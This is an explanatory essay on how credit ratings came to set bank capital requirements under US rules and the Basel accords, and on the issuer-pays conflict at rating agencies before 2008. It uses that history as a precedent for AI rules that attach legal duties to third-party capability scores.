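# Credit ratings in bank capital rules as a precedent for third-party AI capability scores

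## Bank capital, credit ratings and AI tiers: the basics

A credit rating is a private company's letter-grade opinion on whether a borrower will repay its debts. Regulators in the United States began writing ratings into their rules in the 1930s. Under Basel II, an international standard that banking supervisors agreed in 2004, the capital a bank must hold against a loan can depend on the borrower's rating, and usually the borrower chose the rating agency and paid it. In July 2007 the agencies began to downgrade huge numbers of mortgage securities, some of which fell quickly from high grades to junk. Congress later ordered federal regulators to take ratings out of their rules, as Soroushian recounts in *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016). A regulator of artificial intelligence could similarly have an outside organisation test a model and use the score to determine the developer's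 legal duties. Whether the banking experience is a useful guide depends on how bank capital works and how regulators used ratings.

### What capital is for

A bank gets most of the money it lends from depositors, bondholders and other banks, and owes it back to them. The rest, called capital, belongs to the shareholders, who either paid it in when they bought shares or left it in the bank as undistributed profit. Capital is a source of funding, and the bank has usually lent it out with the rest of its money rather than kept it as cash.

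Capital matters because it takes losses first. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million of capital from shareholders. If $5 million of the loans go bad, the shareholders have $3 million left and the depositors lose nothing. If $10 million go bad, the bank owes depositors $92 million but has only $90 million.

Without regulation, shareholders tend to want a thinner cushion than this. Financing more of the lending with other people's money raises their return in a good year, while in a very bad year part of the loss falls on depositors or on the government that insures them. So regulators set a minimum. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that the central bank governors of ten large economies set up in 1975, wrote the first international minimum in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), generally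 known as Basel I. The accord aimed to make the banking system sounder and competition between countries fairer, since a country that lets its banks run on very little capital gives them an advantage over foreign rivals. It also required at least half of a bank's capital to be shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The rest may include weaker items, such as certain long-term debts that rank behind the bank's other debts.

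### The arithmetic of one loan

The rule combines three numbers:

minimum capital = exposure × risk weight × 8%

The exposure is roughly the amount the borrower owes, minus any amount the bank has already written down on that loan. The risk weight is a percentage that reflects how risky the exposure is. Multiplying the two gives the risk-weighted assets. The bank adds these up across all its lending, adds further amounts for market and operational risk, and must have total capital of at least 8% of the sum. The formula comes from the Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II that contains the calculations, though the 8% minimum dates from 1988.

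For a loan of $100 million, the result depends entirely on the weight:

| Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $20 million | $1.6 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $4 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $8 million |
| 150% | $150 million | $12 million |

$8 million of capital supports one such loan at a weight of 100%, or five at 20%. A bank short of capital therefore has a strong reason to want low weights, whether or not it expects the borrower to repay, so it matters a good deal who picks the weight.

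Under the standardised approach, the rules set the risk weights and every bank applies the same ones. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* sets out the current form. The alternative is the internal ratings-based approach, under which a bank with its supervisor's explicit approval relies on its own system for grading borrowers.

Bank capital rules use outside credit ratings in the standardised approach. This approach sets risk weights in advance, so it needs a way to sort borrowers, and rating agencies have already sorted many of them.

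### What a rating claims

Credit ratings are ordinal. Some scales rank borrowers by the chance of default alone, while others also account for how much lenders would lose. A company rated AAA, the top grade, is in the agency's opinion less likely to default than one rated BBB, but the grades are not probabilities, and the step from AAA to AA need not equal the step from BBB to BB. An agency can therefore rank borrowers correctly but misjudge how likely they are to default. If every borrower became twice as likely to default, the ranking might not change. But a capital rule converts each grade into a specific dollar amount, so it requires an accurate measure of the level of risk.

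The cutoff for "investment grade" has had more legal weight than any other line on the rating scale. Debt is investment grade if Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates it BBB- or better, or Moody's rates it Baa3 or better (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Debt rated lower is called "high yield" or "junk".

John Moody started the credit rating business in 1909 with a manual grading the securities of American railways. Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch followed between 1916 and 1924, and Poor's and Standard later merged to form S&P. The agencies sold their manuals to investors, a model that a Mercatus Center history calls "investor pays". The large agencies did not switch to charging borrowers until between 1968 and 1970. Investors use ratings because few can study every company whose bonds they might hold. Borrowers want them because a good grade makes debt cheaper. Moody's, S&P and Fitch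 now control roughly 85 percent of the market, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history of how American securities law came to rely on them.

### How ratings entered the rules, 1931 to 1975

For two decades, nobody had to use a rating. Investors paid for the agencies' manuals because they found them useful, which an article from Competition Policy International describes as meeting "a market test". By one estimate, at least one of the agencies had rated more than 98% of American corporate debt by 1928.

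In 1931, during the Depression, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, let banks carry bonds rated Baa or higher at their purchase price but required them to write down part of the value of lower-rated bonds. Write-downs reduce capital, so this was already a capital rule that depended on private ratings. Insurance regulators followed in 1932, with the cutoff one grade lower. On February 15, 1936, the Comptroller barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds and relied on the rating manuals to identify them. About half of the bonds traded on the New York Stock Exchange immediately became ineligible, although banks could keep those they already held.

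*The Costs of Curbing Speculation* (Bernstein, 2019) measured the effects of the 1936 ruling by comparing bonds just above and just below the investment-grade line, including bonds of the same company that fell on different sides of it. Yields on the speculative bonds rose after the announcement and stayed higher, and the shares of companies that depended on such bonds fell by 3 to 5%. Bonds and companies that the ruling did not affect showed no comparable movement, so a general economic shock is an unlikely explanation, though the study rests on a single event.

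Some of this damage would have followed from any ban on risky bonds. Other effects look specific to the use of ratings. The economist Lawrence White later wrote that the raters' judgements "had attained the force of law". Bernstein found a company near the boundary that cut the size of its bond issue to get an investment-grade rating, and some statistical signs that others did the same, though the evidence on how much companies borrowed is weaker than the evidence on prices. The agencies had always rated bonds that were already trading, but after the ruling they began to rate them before issue.

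The next step concerned broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Since 1942 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, had limited how much many of them could borrow relative to their capital. When calculating its capital, a firm had to count some of its securities at less than full value, a discount called a haircut. For thirty years the SEC set the haircuts itself. After a wave of broker failures around 1970, it decided to tighten the rule and extend it to large firms that had previously been exempt. Its draft of late 1972 did not mention rating agencies.

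Ratings entered the SEC's rule through the public consultation. The New York Stock Exchange had long told its members to use ratings for haircuts, and firms close to the exchange urged the SEC to apply the same method to everyone. Of the 151 letters the SEC received, only thirteen mentioned the rating agencies, and nine recommended making their ratings mandatory. Some SEC staff thought market prices were a better guide. They had a recent example, because a division of Moody's had rated the Penn Central railway's debt "prime" until three weeks before the railway went bankrupt in 1970. The archives do not show exactly why the supporters of ratings won. The final rule, published in June 1975, based the haircut on certain securities on the ratings of at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs.

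The rule did not identify these organisations. The SEC first named Moody's, S&P and Fitch in March 1976, in a letter to the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) explains that the SEC had adopted the term solely for this calculation, to separate investment-grade debt from the rest "in a reasonably objective fashion". By 2005 the term also appeared in other American regulators' rules, foreign regulation and private contracts, but the SEC had still not defined it. A year later, Congress made the SEC publish its criteria for recognising an agency.

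### From Basel I to Basel II

The first Basel accord did not use credit ratings. It had five weights, 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%, and assigned them by type of borrower. Lending to the government of a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, carried a weight of zero. Lending to a bank in one of those countries carried 20%, a home mortgage 50%, and a loan to any private company 100%. The Basel Committee deliberately kept the scheme simple and acknowledged that it involved "broad-brush judgements".

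A bank needed $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to a company, whether that company was the soundest in the country or on the edge of bankruptcy. The weaker company would pay more interest, so if the rule influenced the bank's choice at all, it pushed the bank towards the riskier loan.

The Basel Committee's *A new capital adequacy framework* (1999) opened a consultation on replacing the existing capital rules. After two more rounds of proposals, the Committee published Basel II in June 2004 as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*. Its stated goal was "significantly more risk-sensitive capital requirements". Basel II kept the 8% requirement but changed the risk weights. Under its standardised approach, a bank could use ratings from an external credit assessment institution (ECAI), a rating agency whose ratings the national supervisor accepts for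 capital purposes. Weights for rated companies ran from 20% to 150%, so the same $100 million loan could require as little as $1.6 million of capital or as much as $12 million.

Risk-sensitive capital rules require somebody to judge the borrowers, and a single banking system has far more borrowers than any public office could examine. Basel II let banks with good enough internal systems grade their own borrowers, but many had no such systems, and a bank that grades its own borrowers has an obvious reason to be generous. The rating agencies had already graded many large borrowers on published scales, and a supervisor could approve a handful of agencies much more easily than it could check thousands of loans. Relying on them was a sensible solution, though the Basel Committee allowed national supervisors to ignore ratings and weight every company at 100%, as before.

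Doubts about how the rules had affected ratings became prominent after the crisis began. The Joint Forum's *Stocktaking on the use of credit ratings* (2009) surveyed banking, securities and insurance authorities. The request that led to the survey suggested that authorities review whether their rules had unintentionally given ratings an "official seal of approval" that discouraged investors from doing their own checking.

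### The same design for AI

A capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI model performs on a set of tests, such as the share of programming or biology problems it solves. A default tier is the set of obligations that automatically applies to a model or its developer before anyone has assessed the risk of that particular model. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices.

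A hypothetical statute might require developers to register every model, and require any model that scores 60 or more on a certain group of tests to pass a security audit before release. If an evaluator gives a new model a 58, the developer only has to register it. The evaluator's role here is like the rating agency's, and the model's tier corresponds to the risk weight. But a high credit rating lowers a bank's capital requirement, while a high capability score adds to a developer's requirements. The developer therefore presumably wants a low score, unlike a borrower, who wants a high rating.

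With both credit ratings and AI capability scores, a private organisation gives an opinion and a public rule attaches a duty to it. John Moody's first readers were free to ignore his grades, but banks in 1936 had to take them into account. What happens when a private assessor's grade sets a legal obligation?

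## How Basel turned a rating into a capital requirement

Under Basel II, a national supervisor had to recognise a rating agency and decide which risk weight each of its grades would carry before the grades could affect a bank's capital requirement. A bank then had to choose the agency and apply the weights to its loans. Most of this procedure survives in the current Basel standards. The supervisor does not examine individual borrowers, so the agency's rating largely determines how much capital the bank must hold against a particular loan.

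### Recognising an agency

A supervisor may accept an agency as an ECAI only if the agency meets a list of published criteria. The Basel Committee originally had six:

- **Objectivity.** The agency's method must be rigorous and systematic. The agency must have had it in place, and tested it against past results, for at least one year and preferably three.
- **Independence.** Political or economic pressure should not influence the ratings.
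- **Access and transparency.** The agency should publish its ratings, the main reasons for them, its general methods, and whether the borrower took part.
- **Disclosure.** The agency should say what each grade means, how many borrowers with that grade actually defaulted, and in general terms how it gets paid.
- **Resources.** It needs enough staff to do good work and to stay in regular contact with the borrower's managers.
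- **Credibility.** It counts in an agency's favour if investors, insurers and trading partners already rely on its ratings. The agency also needs procedures to protect confidential information.

A supervisor could check most of these criteria without deciding whether any particular grade was right. That kept the job manageable, but an agency could meet most of them and still misjudge borrowers. The credibility criterion also favoured established agencies. The Committee wanted supervisors to make the recognition process public to avoid unnecessary barriers to entry, and an agency could qualify while working in only one country. But a newcomer still had to wait at least a year and had few users as evidence of its credibility.

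The independence criterion did not stop borrowers from paying for their own ratings, and they may still do so. The Basel Committee's current list, which dates from the 2017 revision, has eight criteria and is stricter about disclosure. An agency must now reveal when the rated party is paying and when a single client provides 10% or more of its annual revenue. It must also tell the supervisor about significant changes to its methods.

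### Matching grades to defaults

After recognizing a rating agency, the supervisor must still assign the agency's grades to risk weights, a step called mapping. Each agency's grades need their own mapping because one agency's BBB may not mean the same as another's. Agencies define default differently and rate different groups of borrowers.

The main statistic is the three-year cumulative default rate. Take all the companies that hold a certain grade on a given date, and count the share that default within the next three years. If 200 companies are rated BBB and two of them default in that time, the rate is 1%. A supervisor compares the agency's average over ten years with a long-run reference value, and its two most recent results with a pair of upper limits. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) gives the same figures as Basel II did in 2004:

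| Grade | Reference rate | Monitoring level | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA | 0.10% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| A | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| BBB | 1.00% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| BB | 7.50% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| B | 20.00% | 28.6% | 35.0% |

At the top of the scale, the limits are far above the reference rates because defaults there are so rare that chance can strongly affect the observed rate. If an agency has 100 companies in its top two grades, a single default produces a rate of 1%, ten times the reference value. The Committee used simulations to set the monitoring level at the 99th percentile and the trigger level at the 99.9th, so an agency with ordinary standards should rarely exceed either by chance.

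In an annex to Basel II, the Basel Committee made the supervisor's response depend on which limit the agency's default rate has passed. If the rate is above the monitoring level, the supervisor should ask the agency why its record is so much worse than normal. If the reason is that its standards have slipped, the grade should get a higher risk weight. If the rate exceeds the trigger level two years running, the supervisor should presume that the agency's standards are too weak and raise the weight, unless there is evidence of another cause. The agency can get the old weight back by keeping its default rate below the monitoring level for two consecutive years.

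This is a real check because supervisors can observe whether a company defaults within a few years, but it is slow. A supervisor doing the calculation in 2024 would use grades from 2012 to 2021, since companies graded later had not yet had three years to default. If an agency loosened its standards in 2021, the first full result would arrive in 2024 and the second in 2025, so the agency could give generous grades for about four years before the presumption applied. A supervisor who acted at the monitoring level could respond sooner.

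The check is also weak against mistakes that all the agencies make together, because the Committee derived its reference values from the major agencies' combined record. If several agencies exceed the trigger level at once, the annex suggests that the cause may be a temporary shock rather than falling standards, in which case the weights can stay the same. Supervisors were still supposed to watch for falling standards, but they would have to distinguish them from a temporary shock in the middle of a crisis. All of these figures are guidance, so supervisors can depart from them.

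If a new agency doesn't have ten years of results, the supervisor can ask it to estimate its long-run default rates and later hold it accountable for that estimate.

### The Basel II tables

A bank first tells its supervisor which of the recognised agencies it will use, a step called nomination. A loan counts as rated only if a nominated agency has rated it, so the same loan can count as rated at one bank but not at another.

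The Basel Committee published these weights in 2004, using S&P's notation as an example. A securitisation turns a pool of loans, such as mortgages, into several layers of securities called tranches. Losses in the pool reduce the lowest tranche to zero before they affect the next one up.

| Rating | Government | Company | Securitisation tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| A+ to A- | 20% | 50% | 50% |
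| BBB+ to BBB- | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| BB+ to BB- | 100% | 100% | 350% |
| B+ to B- | 100% | 150% | Deduction |
| Below B- | 150% | 150% | Deduction |
| Unrated | 100% | 100% | Deduction, with exceptions |

Deduction means that the bank subtracts the entire holding from its capital. In effect, a $100 million tranche uses up $100 million.

National supervisors could set a lower weight for a bank's lending to its own government in domestic currency, regardless of the government's credit rating. They could also replace private ratings with country risk scores from export credit agencies, which insure exporters against default abroad.

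A government's rating could affect other borrowers too. Under one of two options for lending between banks, every bank in a country carried a weight one category worse than its government's. If an agency cut the government from A- to BBB+, the government's weight rose from 20% to 50% and that of the country's banks from 50% to 100%, even if nothing had changed at the banks.

### Cliff effects

For a $100 million loan to a company rated A-, the weight is 50%, so the bank needs $100 million × 50% × 8% = $4 million of capital. If the agency lowers the company to BBB+, the next grade down, the weight becomes 100% and the bank needs $8 million.

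Regulators call this a cliff effect. A small change in a grade near a boundary causes a large change in the requirement, even though the company may have changed very little. The reference default rate for the BBB grades is four times the rate for the A grades, but those are averages across each group, and two companies on either side of the boundary presumably differ much less.

A bank with no capital to spare has to find the extra $4 million or lend less. At a weight of 100%, $4 million of capital supports $50 million of lending, so a slightly lower rating of one company by one agency could mean $50 million less credit for other borrowers. Downgrades also tend to cluster in recessions, when raising new capital is hardest.

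Elsewhere on the scale, a company can fall five steps, from BBB+ to BB-, and lose its investment-grade status while its risk weight stays at 100%. Yet the reference default rate rises from 1% for the BBB grades to 7.5% for the BB grades. Capital doesn't have to rise in exact proportion to defaults, but a table that doubles the requirement at one step and leaves it unchanged over the next five measures risk crudely.

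A lower rating raised the capital requirement much more for securitisations than for ordinary company loans. A $100 million securitisation tranche needed $1.6 million of capital if it was rated AAA and $28 million if it was rated BB, where the risk weight was 350%. A company loan of the same size needed $1.6 million at AAA and $8 million at BB. Most of the increase for securitisations came at a single step, from BBB- to BB+, which raised the requirement from $8 million to $28 million. The step from BB- to B+ raised it to the full $100 million.

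Treating tranches more harshly makes sense because a 5% loss on a pool of mortgages wipes out a tranche that covers the first 5% of losses. But it also meant that a lot of capital depended on the rating being right. Basel II was still coming into force when the mass downgrades of 2007 began. Under its table, a bank whose $100 million tranche fell from AAA to BB needed another $26.4 million in capital, at a time when other banks with similar securities also needed more.

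A bank that had created the securitisation could not use the 350% weight for a BB tranche it kept, and had to deduct the whole amount from its capital.

Banks with approved internal models could grade their own corporate borrowers, but if a securitization tranche had a rating, Basel II made them use a separate table that also depended on that rating. The risk weight was 7% for the safest AAA tranches and 425% for BB tranches, so a $100 million holding required $560,000 of capital at the lower weight and $34 million at the higher one. Even the largest and most sophisticated banks therefore relied on outside ratings for some of the most complicated securities they held.

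Any rule that sorts borrowers into a few categories will have cliffs. The hypothetical AI law with a threshold of 60 would have one between 59 and 60. A cliff also makes it valuable to influence a single grade, and an agency may hesitate to announce a downgrade when it knows the consequences. The current Basel criteria forbid an agency to delay or withhold a rating decision because of its potential effects.

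### Borrowers without a rating

Under Basel II, a bank had to hold $12 million of capital against a $100 million loan to a company rated B, but only $8 million if the same company had no rating. Both a weak company and its bank therefore had a reason to want the company to stay unrated.

This apparent mistake was better than penalising companies for having no rating, which would have raised the cost of lending to all unrated companies, including sound businesses that had never needed to sell bonds. Neisen (2018) notes in *Basel IV* that in many jurisdictions only a small number of mainly large companies had a rating, so the vast majority kept the weight they had under Basel I. As a result, Basel II made the standardised approach more sensitive to risk mainly for lending to governments and, in some countries, to banks. It changed much less for ordinary companies than the table suggests.

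The Committee tried to limit abuse of this gap. Supervisors were supposed to raise the standard weight for unrated companies if defaults in their country justified it, and an unrated company could not get a lower weight than its own government. To stop banks from avoiding a poor rating by making a separate, unrated loan, the rules gave that loan the same high weight if it ranked equal to or below the rated debt for repayment. This applied whether the poor rating was on the company or on one of its debts. A high rating on one bond could lower the weight of an unrated loan only if the loan ranked at least as high as the bond.

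The rules created the opposite incentive for securitisations. A bank usually had to deduct an unrated tranche in full from its capital. The main exception was the most senior tranche, for which the bank could use the average risk weight of the underlying loans if it knew at all times what was in the pool. Anyone hoping to sell the other tranches to banks more or less had to get them rated.

### When agencies disagree

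Agencies often rate the same borrower differently. If only one of the bank's nominated agencies has rated the loan, the bank uses that rating. If two have, it uses the one with the higher weight. If there are three or more, the bank takes the two lowest weights and applies the higher of them. With the Basel II weights for companies, this gives:

| Ratings | Their weights | Weight the bank applies |
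|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| A and BBB | 50%, 100% | 100% |
| A, A- and BBB | 50%, 50%, 100% | 50% |
| AA, A and BBB | 20%, 50%, 100% | 50% |

When a company has at least two ratings, then, the second-lowest weight applies. This is more demanding than letting the bank use the best grade. A company with one good rating gains nothing in capital terms from a second, because a second rating can never lower the weight. But a company with one good and one mediocre rating might want to pay for a third, which could lower the weight and can never raise it.

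Other rules stop the bank from choosing its agency loan by loan. It must use its nominated agencies consistently, for its own risk management as well as for capital, and may not "cherry-pick" their ratings or switch agencies arbitrarily. Under Basel II, it could not use different agencies for different tranches of the same securitisation. If the supervisor let a bank ignore company ratings, the bank had to ignore all of them. A bank also cannot apply one company's rating to another company in the same group.

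These rules all govern the bank, but by the time the bank applies them, the borrower, or the firm arranging a securitisation, has already chosen which agencies to hire. It may have asked several for a preliminary view and paid only the most generous for a public rating, a practice known as rating shopping. The bank then finds only one rating and correctly applies the rule for that case. The less favourable opinions were never published, so they don't affect the risk weight.

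The Basel Committee evidently knows about this, since its current list of conflicts that an agency must disclose includes giving a borrower a preliminary indication of its credit quality before the borrower hires the agency. But a discarded opinion still does not count as a rating, even when the agency discloses the conflict.

Agencies can sometimes publish unsolicited ratings, which are ratings of borrowers that did not hire them. In principle, these make it harder for a borrower to benefit from hiring the most generous of three agencies, because one of the others could publish a lower grade, and the rule for two ratings would then require the higher risk weight. Under Basel, banks should generally use solicited ratings, though a supervisor may allow unsolicited ones if satisfied that they are of similar quality. One worry is that an agency could publish a harsh grade to pressure a company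 into hiring it. Under Basel II, supervisors were to consider withdrawing recognition from an agency that did this, and the 2017 revision made avoiding such conduct one of the eight criteria. The concern is reasonable, but excluding unsolicited ratings also gives borrowers more control over which ratings affect capital requirements.

### The 2017 revision

The Basel Committee published a revised standardised approach in December 2017. For countries that allow ratings, the Basel Committee left the weights for governments unchanged and altered those for companies in one place:

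| Company rating | Basel II | 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 20% | 20% |
| A+ to A- | 50% | 50% |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 100% | 75% |
| BB+ to BB- | 100% | 100% |
| Below BB- | 150% | 150% |
| Unrated | 100% | 100%, with separate treatment for smaller companies |

A downgrade from A- to BBB+ now raises the capital required for a $100 million loan from $4 million to $6 million. Before the revision, the same downgrade raised it to $8 million. The remaining $2 million is now added when the rating falls from BBB- to BB+, which is the investment-grade line and previously made no difference to the weight of a company loan. A loan to a company rated below BB- still requires more capital than a loan to an unrated company.

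The securitisation table changed much more. The Basel Committee's *Securitisation* replaces a few broad bands with a separate weight for almost every grade. The weight also depends on whether the tranche is the most senior, how soon it matures and how thick it is. For $100 million of a five-year senior tranche, a bank now needs $1.6 million of capital if the rating is AAA and $14.4 million if it is BB. For the same amount of a very thin five-year tranche lower in the structure, it needs $5.6 million and $60.8 million, although thicker tranches require less.

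The steps are now smaller. In that thin five-year tranche, a downgrade from BBB- to BB+ raises the requirement by 38%, from $33.6 million to $46.4 million. Under Basel II, the same downgrade multiplied it by three and a half. But nearly every change of grade now affects capital, and a large jump remains at the bottom of the scale, where the requirement for a senior five-year tranche rises from $40.4 million at CCC- to the full $100 million below that grade.

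The revision also required banks to check the ratings they use. A bank must study its borrowers when it first lends and at least once a year afterwards, and consider whether the rating reflects the risk. If it finds more risk than the rating implies, it must raise the loan's risk weight by at least one category. For a loan to a company rated A-, for example, the weight would rise from 50% to at least 75%. A bank can never use this due diligence to justify a lower weight than the rating gives. Lending to governments and certain public bodies is exempt.

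This means the rating sets a minimum capital requirement. A bank can't lower its requirement by judging a borrower safer than the agency does, which removes one obvious opportunity for abuse. If it finds that the borrower is riskier, it is supposed to raise its requirement. Because banks have a financial reason not to reach that conclusion, the rule depends heavily on supervisors checking that they have assessed the risk properly. I expect banks to act on glaring problems but to judge doubtful cases more favorably than an outsider would.

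### Countries that bar ratings

The 2017 revision contains a separate method for countries whose law does not allow ratings in capital rules. The usual weight for a company is 100%, but the bank may use 65% if it judges the company to be "investment grade". Here the term means that the company can meet its commitments on time and could still do so if the economy or its business worsened, not that an agency has given it a particular rating. The company or its parent must also have securities listed on a recognised exchange.

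This method distinguishes much less between borrowers. For a $100 million loan, a bank needs $5.2 million of capital if it lends to the strongest companies and generally $8 million if it lends to the weakest. With ratings, the range is $1.6 million to $12 million. The risk weight still jumps from 65% to 100%, and the lending bank now decides which weight applies to a company.

For loans to other banks, the method relies more on facts that a supervisor can verify. The lender sorts the borrowing banks into Grades A, B and C, which carry risk weights of 40%, 75% and 150% for all but short-term loans. A Grade A bank must meet its published minimum capital requirements and the buffers above them, while a Grade B bank must meet only the minimum. A bank that misses the minimum, or whose auditor doubts that it can stay in business, gets Grade C. The lender must also judge whether the bank can repay,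 and may have to assign a lower grade than the published figures alone would allow. Countries that permit ratings also use these grades for unrated banks.

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan allow banks to use ratings to calculate their capital requirements, but the United States does not. Like Basel I, its current standardised approach gives companies a flat weight of 100%, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. In March 2026 the American banking agencies proposed a new approach, with a 65% weight for investment-grade companies. It would be compulsory for the largest banks and optional for others, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). On December 1, 2026, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, testified that the Fed expected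 to finalise its capital rules shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

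## When the rated party pays: the issuer-pays conflict

The Basel rules let borrowers pay for their own ratings, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Suppose an investment bank is securitising $1 billion of mortgages. If the rating agency wants 30% of the pool in lower tranches to absorb losses, the bank can sell $700 million of securities as AAA, compared with $750 million if the agency accepts 25%. The bank chooses the agency and pays the fee, so an analyst who insists on 30% may lose the agency a client.

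An agency with no competitors and only one client would still face the issuer-pays conflict, because a bank that dislikes the proposed grades can abandon the deal, leaving the agency with nothing to rate.

A rating can also be too high for reasons that have little to do with payment. If a tranche deserves a BBB and gets an A, the analyst may have knowingly given in to the client. But the analyst may instead have trusted a bad model, and would have made the same mistake if an investor were paying. Or the agencies may have honestly disagreed, and the issuer chose the one that gave the highest rating. An outsider sees the same A in every case, so it is hard to tell from the record of 2008 why ratings were too high.

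### Why the agencies stopped charging investors

Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970. S&P had charged some public borrowers since 1968, but investors went on paying for its ratings of company bonds until 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*

The usual explanation for the switch is copying. A rating is only a few characters long, so a subscriber can easily pass it on, and the photocopiers that spread through offices in the 1960s made it easy to share the analysis too. Suppose a rating costs $10,000 to produce and 100 investors would each pay $200 for it. If they all pay, the agency takes in $20,000. If 60 of them get the rating from a friend instead, which economists call free-riding, the agency takes in $8,000 and loses money. But a borrower wants everyone to see its rating, so an agency that charges the borrower can give the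 rating away without losing income to copying.

Borrowers also became more willing to pay. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a two-year inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, investors lost interest in ratings after the agencies failed to anticipate the crash of 1929, and the business stagnated for decades. Penn Central's bankruptcy in 1970 then frightened bondholders, which gave sound companies a new reason to pay for evidence that they were sound. These explanations are hard to tell apart because they all fit the same few years. Copying can't fully explain the change, though, since some agencies still support themselves through subscriptions.

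### Reputation as a discipline

Defenders of issuer-pays have always had a good argument that agencies won't inflate grades to win fees. Investors ignore grades they don't trust, and borrowers won't pay for grades that investors ignore. An agency that sells generous grades will therefore eventually lose its business, which is worth more than any single fee.

The reply works only if the agency expects to lose more from inflating grades than it gains. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year and would lose five years' income, or $500 million, if investors caught it inflating grades. If $10 million of its annual income comes from complex securities and generous grades would raise that by half, the extra $5 million is worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught that year is below 1%. If complex securities bring in $90 million instead, the same increase adds $45 million, and inflating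 grades is worth the risk whenever the chance is below 9%.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models this conflict. In the model, a rating agency can tell good complex products from bad ones, and it collects its fee only if it gives a good grade and the product sells. Some agencies always tell the truth, while others lie when lying is profitable. Investors can't see which kind an agency is, so they judge it by how its past grades turned out. An agency willing to lie behaves honestly only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, it inflates grades some of the time. It always inflates them if its reputation is good enough, because a false AAA sells best when investors trust the agency that gave it.

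The agencies' income did move in the dangerous direction, towards structured finance, the business of rating securitisations. According to the Senate subcommittee's hearing exhibits, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), S&P earned $517 million from ratings in 2002, including $184 million from structured finance. In 2007 it earned $1.16 billion, including $561 million from structured finance, so the share rose from 36% to 48%. Moody's income from mortgage securities and related products more than tripled, from $61 million in 2002 to $208 million in 2006. These figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, because the model doesn't identify the share at which a real agency stops being honest.

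Reputation is also an imperfect discipline because an agency can look reliable without being reliable. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* explains that an agency combines public information with private information from its own analysts. If the public information is favorable but the analysts have doubts, an agency that publishes those doubts and turns out to be wrong looks incompetent. Going along with the consensus and being wrong does less damage to its reputation, because many others made the same mistake.

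The employees who make a rating agency's decisions may not bear the damage to its reputation. A former managing director at Moody's told the Senate inquiry that managers understood they could lose their jobs if they lost market share. The damage from a bad rating might not appear for years, by which time the manager could have moved on.

The 2008 crisis hurt the agencies, but most of their customers stayed. The shares of Moody's and of S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70% between January 2007 and January 2009, though the whole stock market also fell heavily. By some accounts the three big agencies collected 90% of rating revenue before the crisis, and they still dominate the market. Many investors couldn't have abandoned them, because the rules governing those investors required ratings.

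### Inside the agencies before 2008

The crisis centred on mortgage securities and collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a securitisation whose pool often consists of tranches from other securitisations, such as the BBB tranches of a hundred mortgage pools. An agency could earn up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a CDO, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (*Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis*, 2011). The 2010 exhibits put the top fee at more than $1 million.

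Moody's rated more than 1,200 mortgage deals in 2006, and its mortgage group had about 25 analysts the following year, which works out at nearly one deal per analyst per week. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's rated 30 mortgage securities AAA every working day in 2006.

Internal messages at S&P show how the fear of losing business affected its work. In 2004 S&P lost a large deal to Moody's because it had asked for at least 10% more protection against losses, and an employee wrote that S&P had to deal with the problem before the next deals. In 2005 an S&P research director complained that a better mortgage model could have come out months earlier if the agency had not needed to "massage" its figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to avoid losing business to competitors. Subprime loans go to borrowers with weak credit records, and Alt-A loans require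 little or no proof of income.

Banks also complained about individual analysts. Richard Michalek, a former analyst at Moody's, testified that several banks had asked the agency to keep him off their deals because he examined them too closely. His superior at the time confirmed it. The head of the group admitted to removing analysts from some banks' deals. She said she had done it to protect the analysts from abuse, but could not recall ever banning an abusive banker instead.

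Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 shows how the pressure could produce a bad rating without anyone lying. UBS, which arranged the deal, would not give S&P's analysts the information they asked for, and a senior director at S&P wrote that the deal was unlikely to perform. Days before closing, a tranche meant to be rated BBB failed the model's test by a hundredth of a percentage point. The analysts tried several ways to make it pass, and after another day's work they found a mistake in their own modelling that had counted against the deal. The mistake may well have been real, but analysts who search for mistakes only when a deal fails will mostly find the ones that hurt the deal. S&P rated eight of the nine tranches investment grade in April 2007, including three at AAA. By October Moody's had cut all but one to junk, and the following year the CDO was liquidated.

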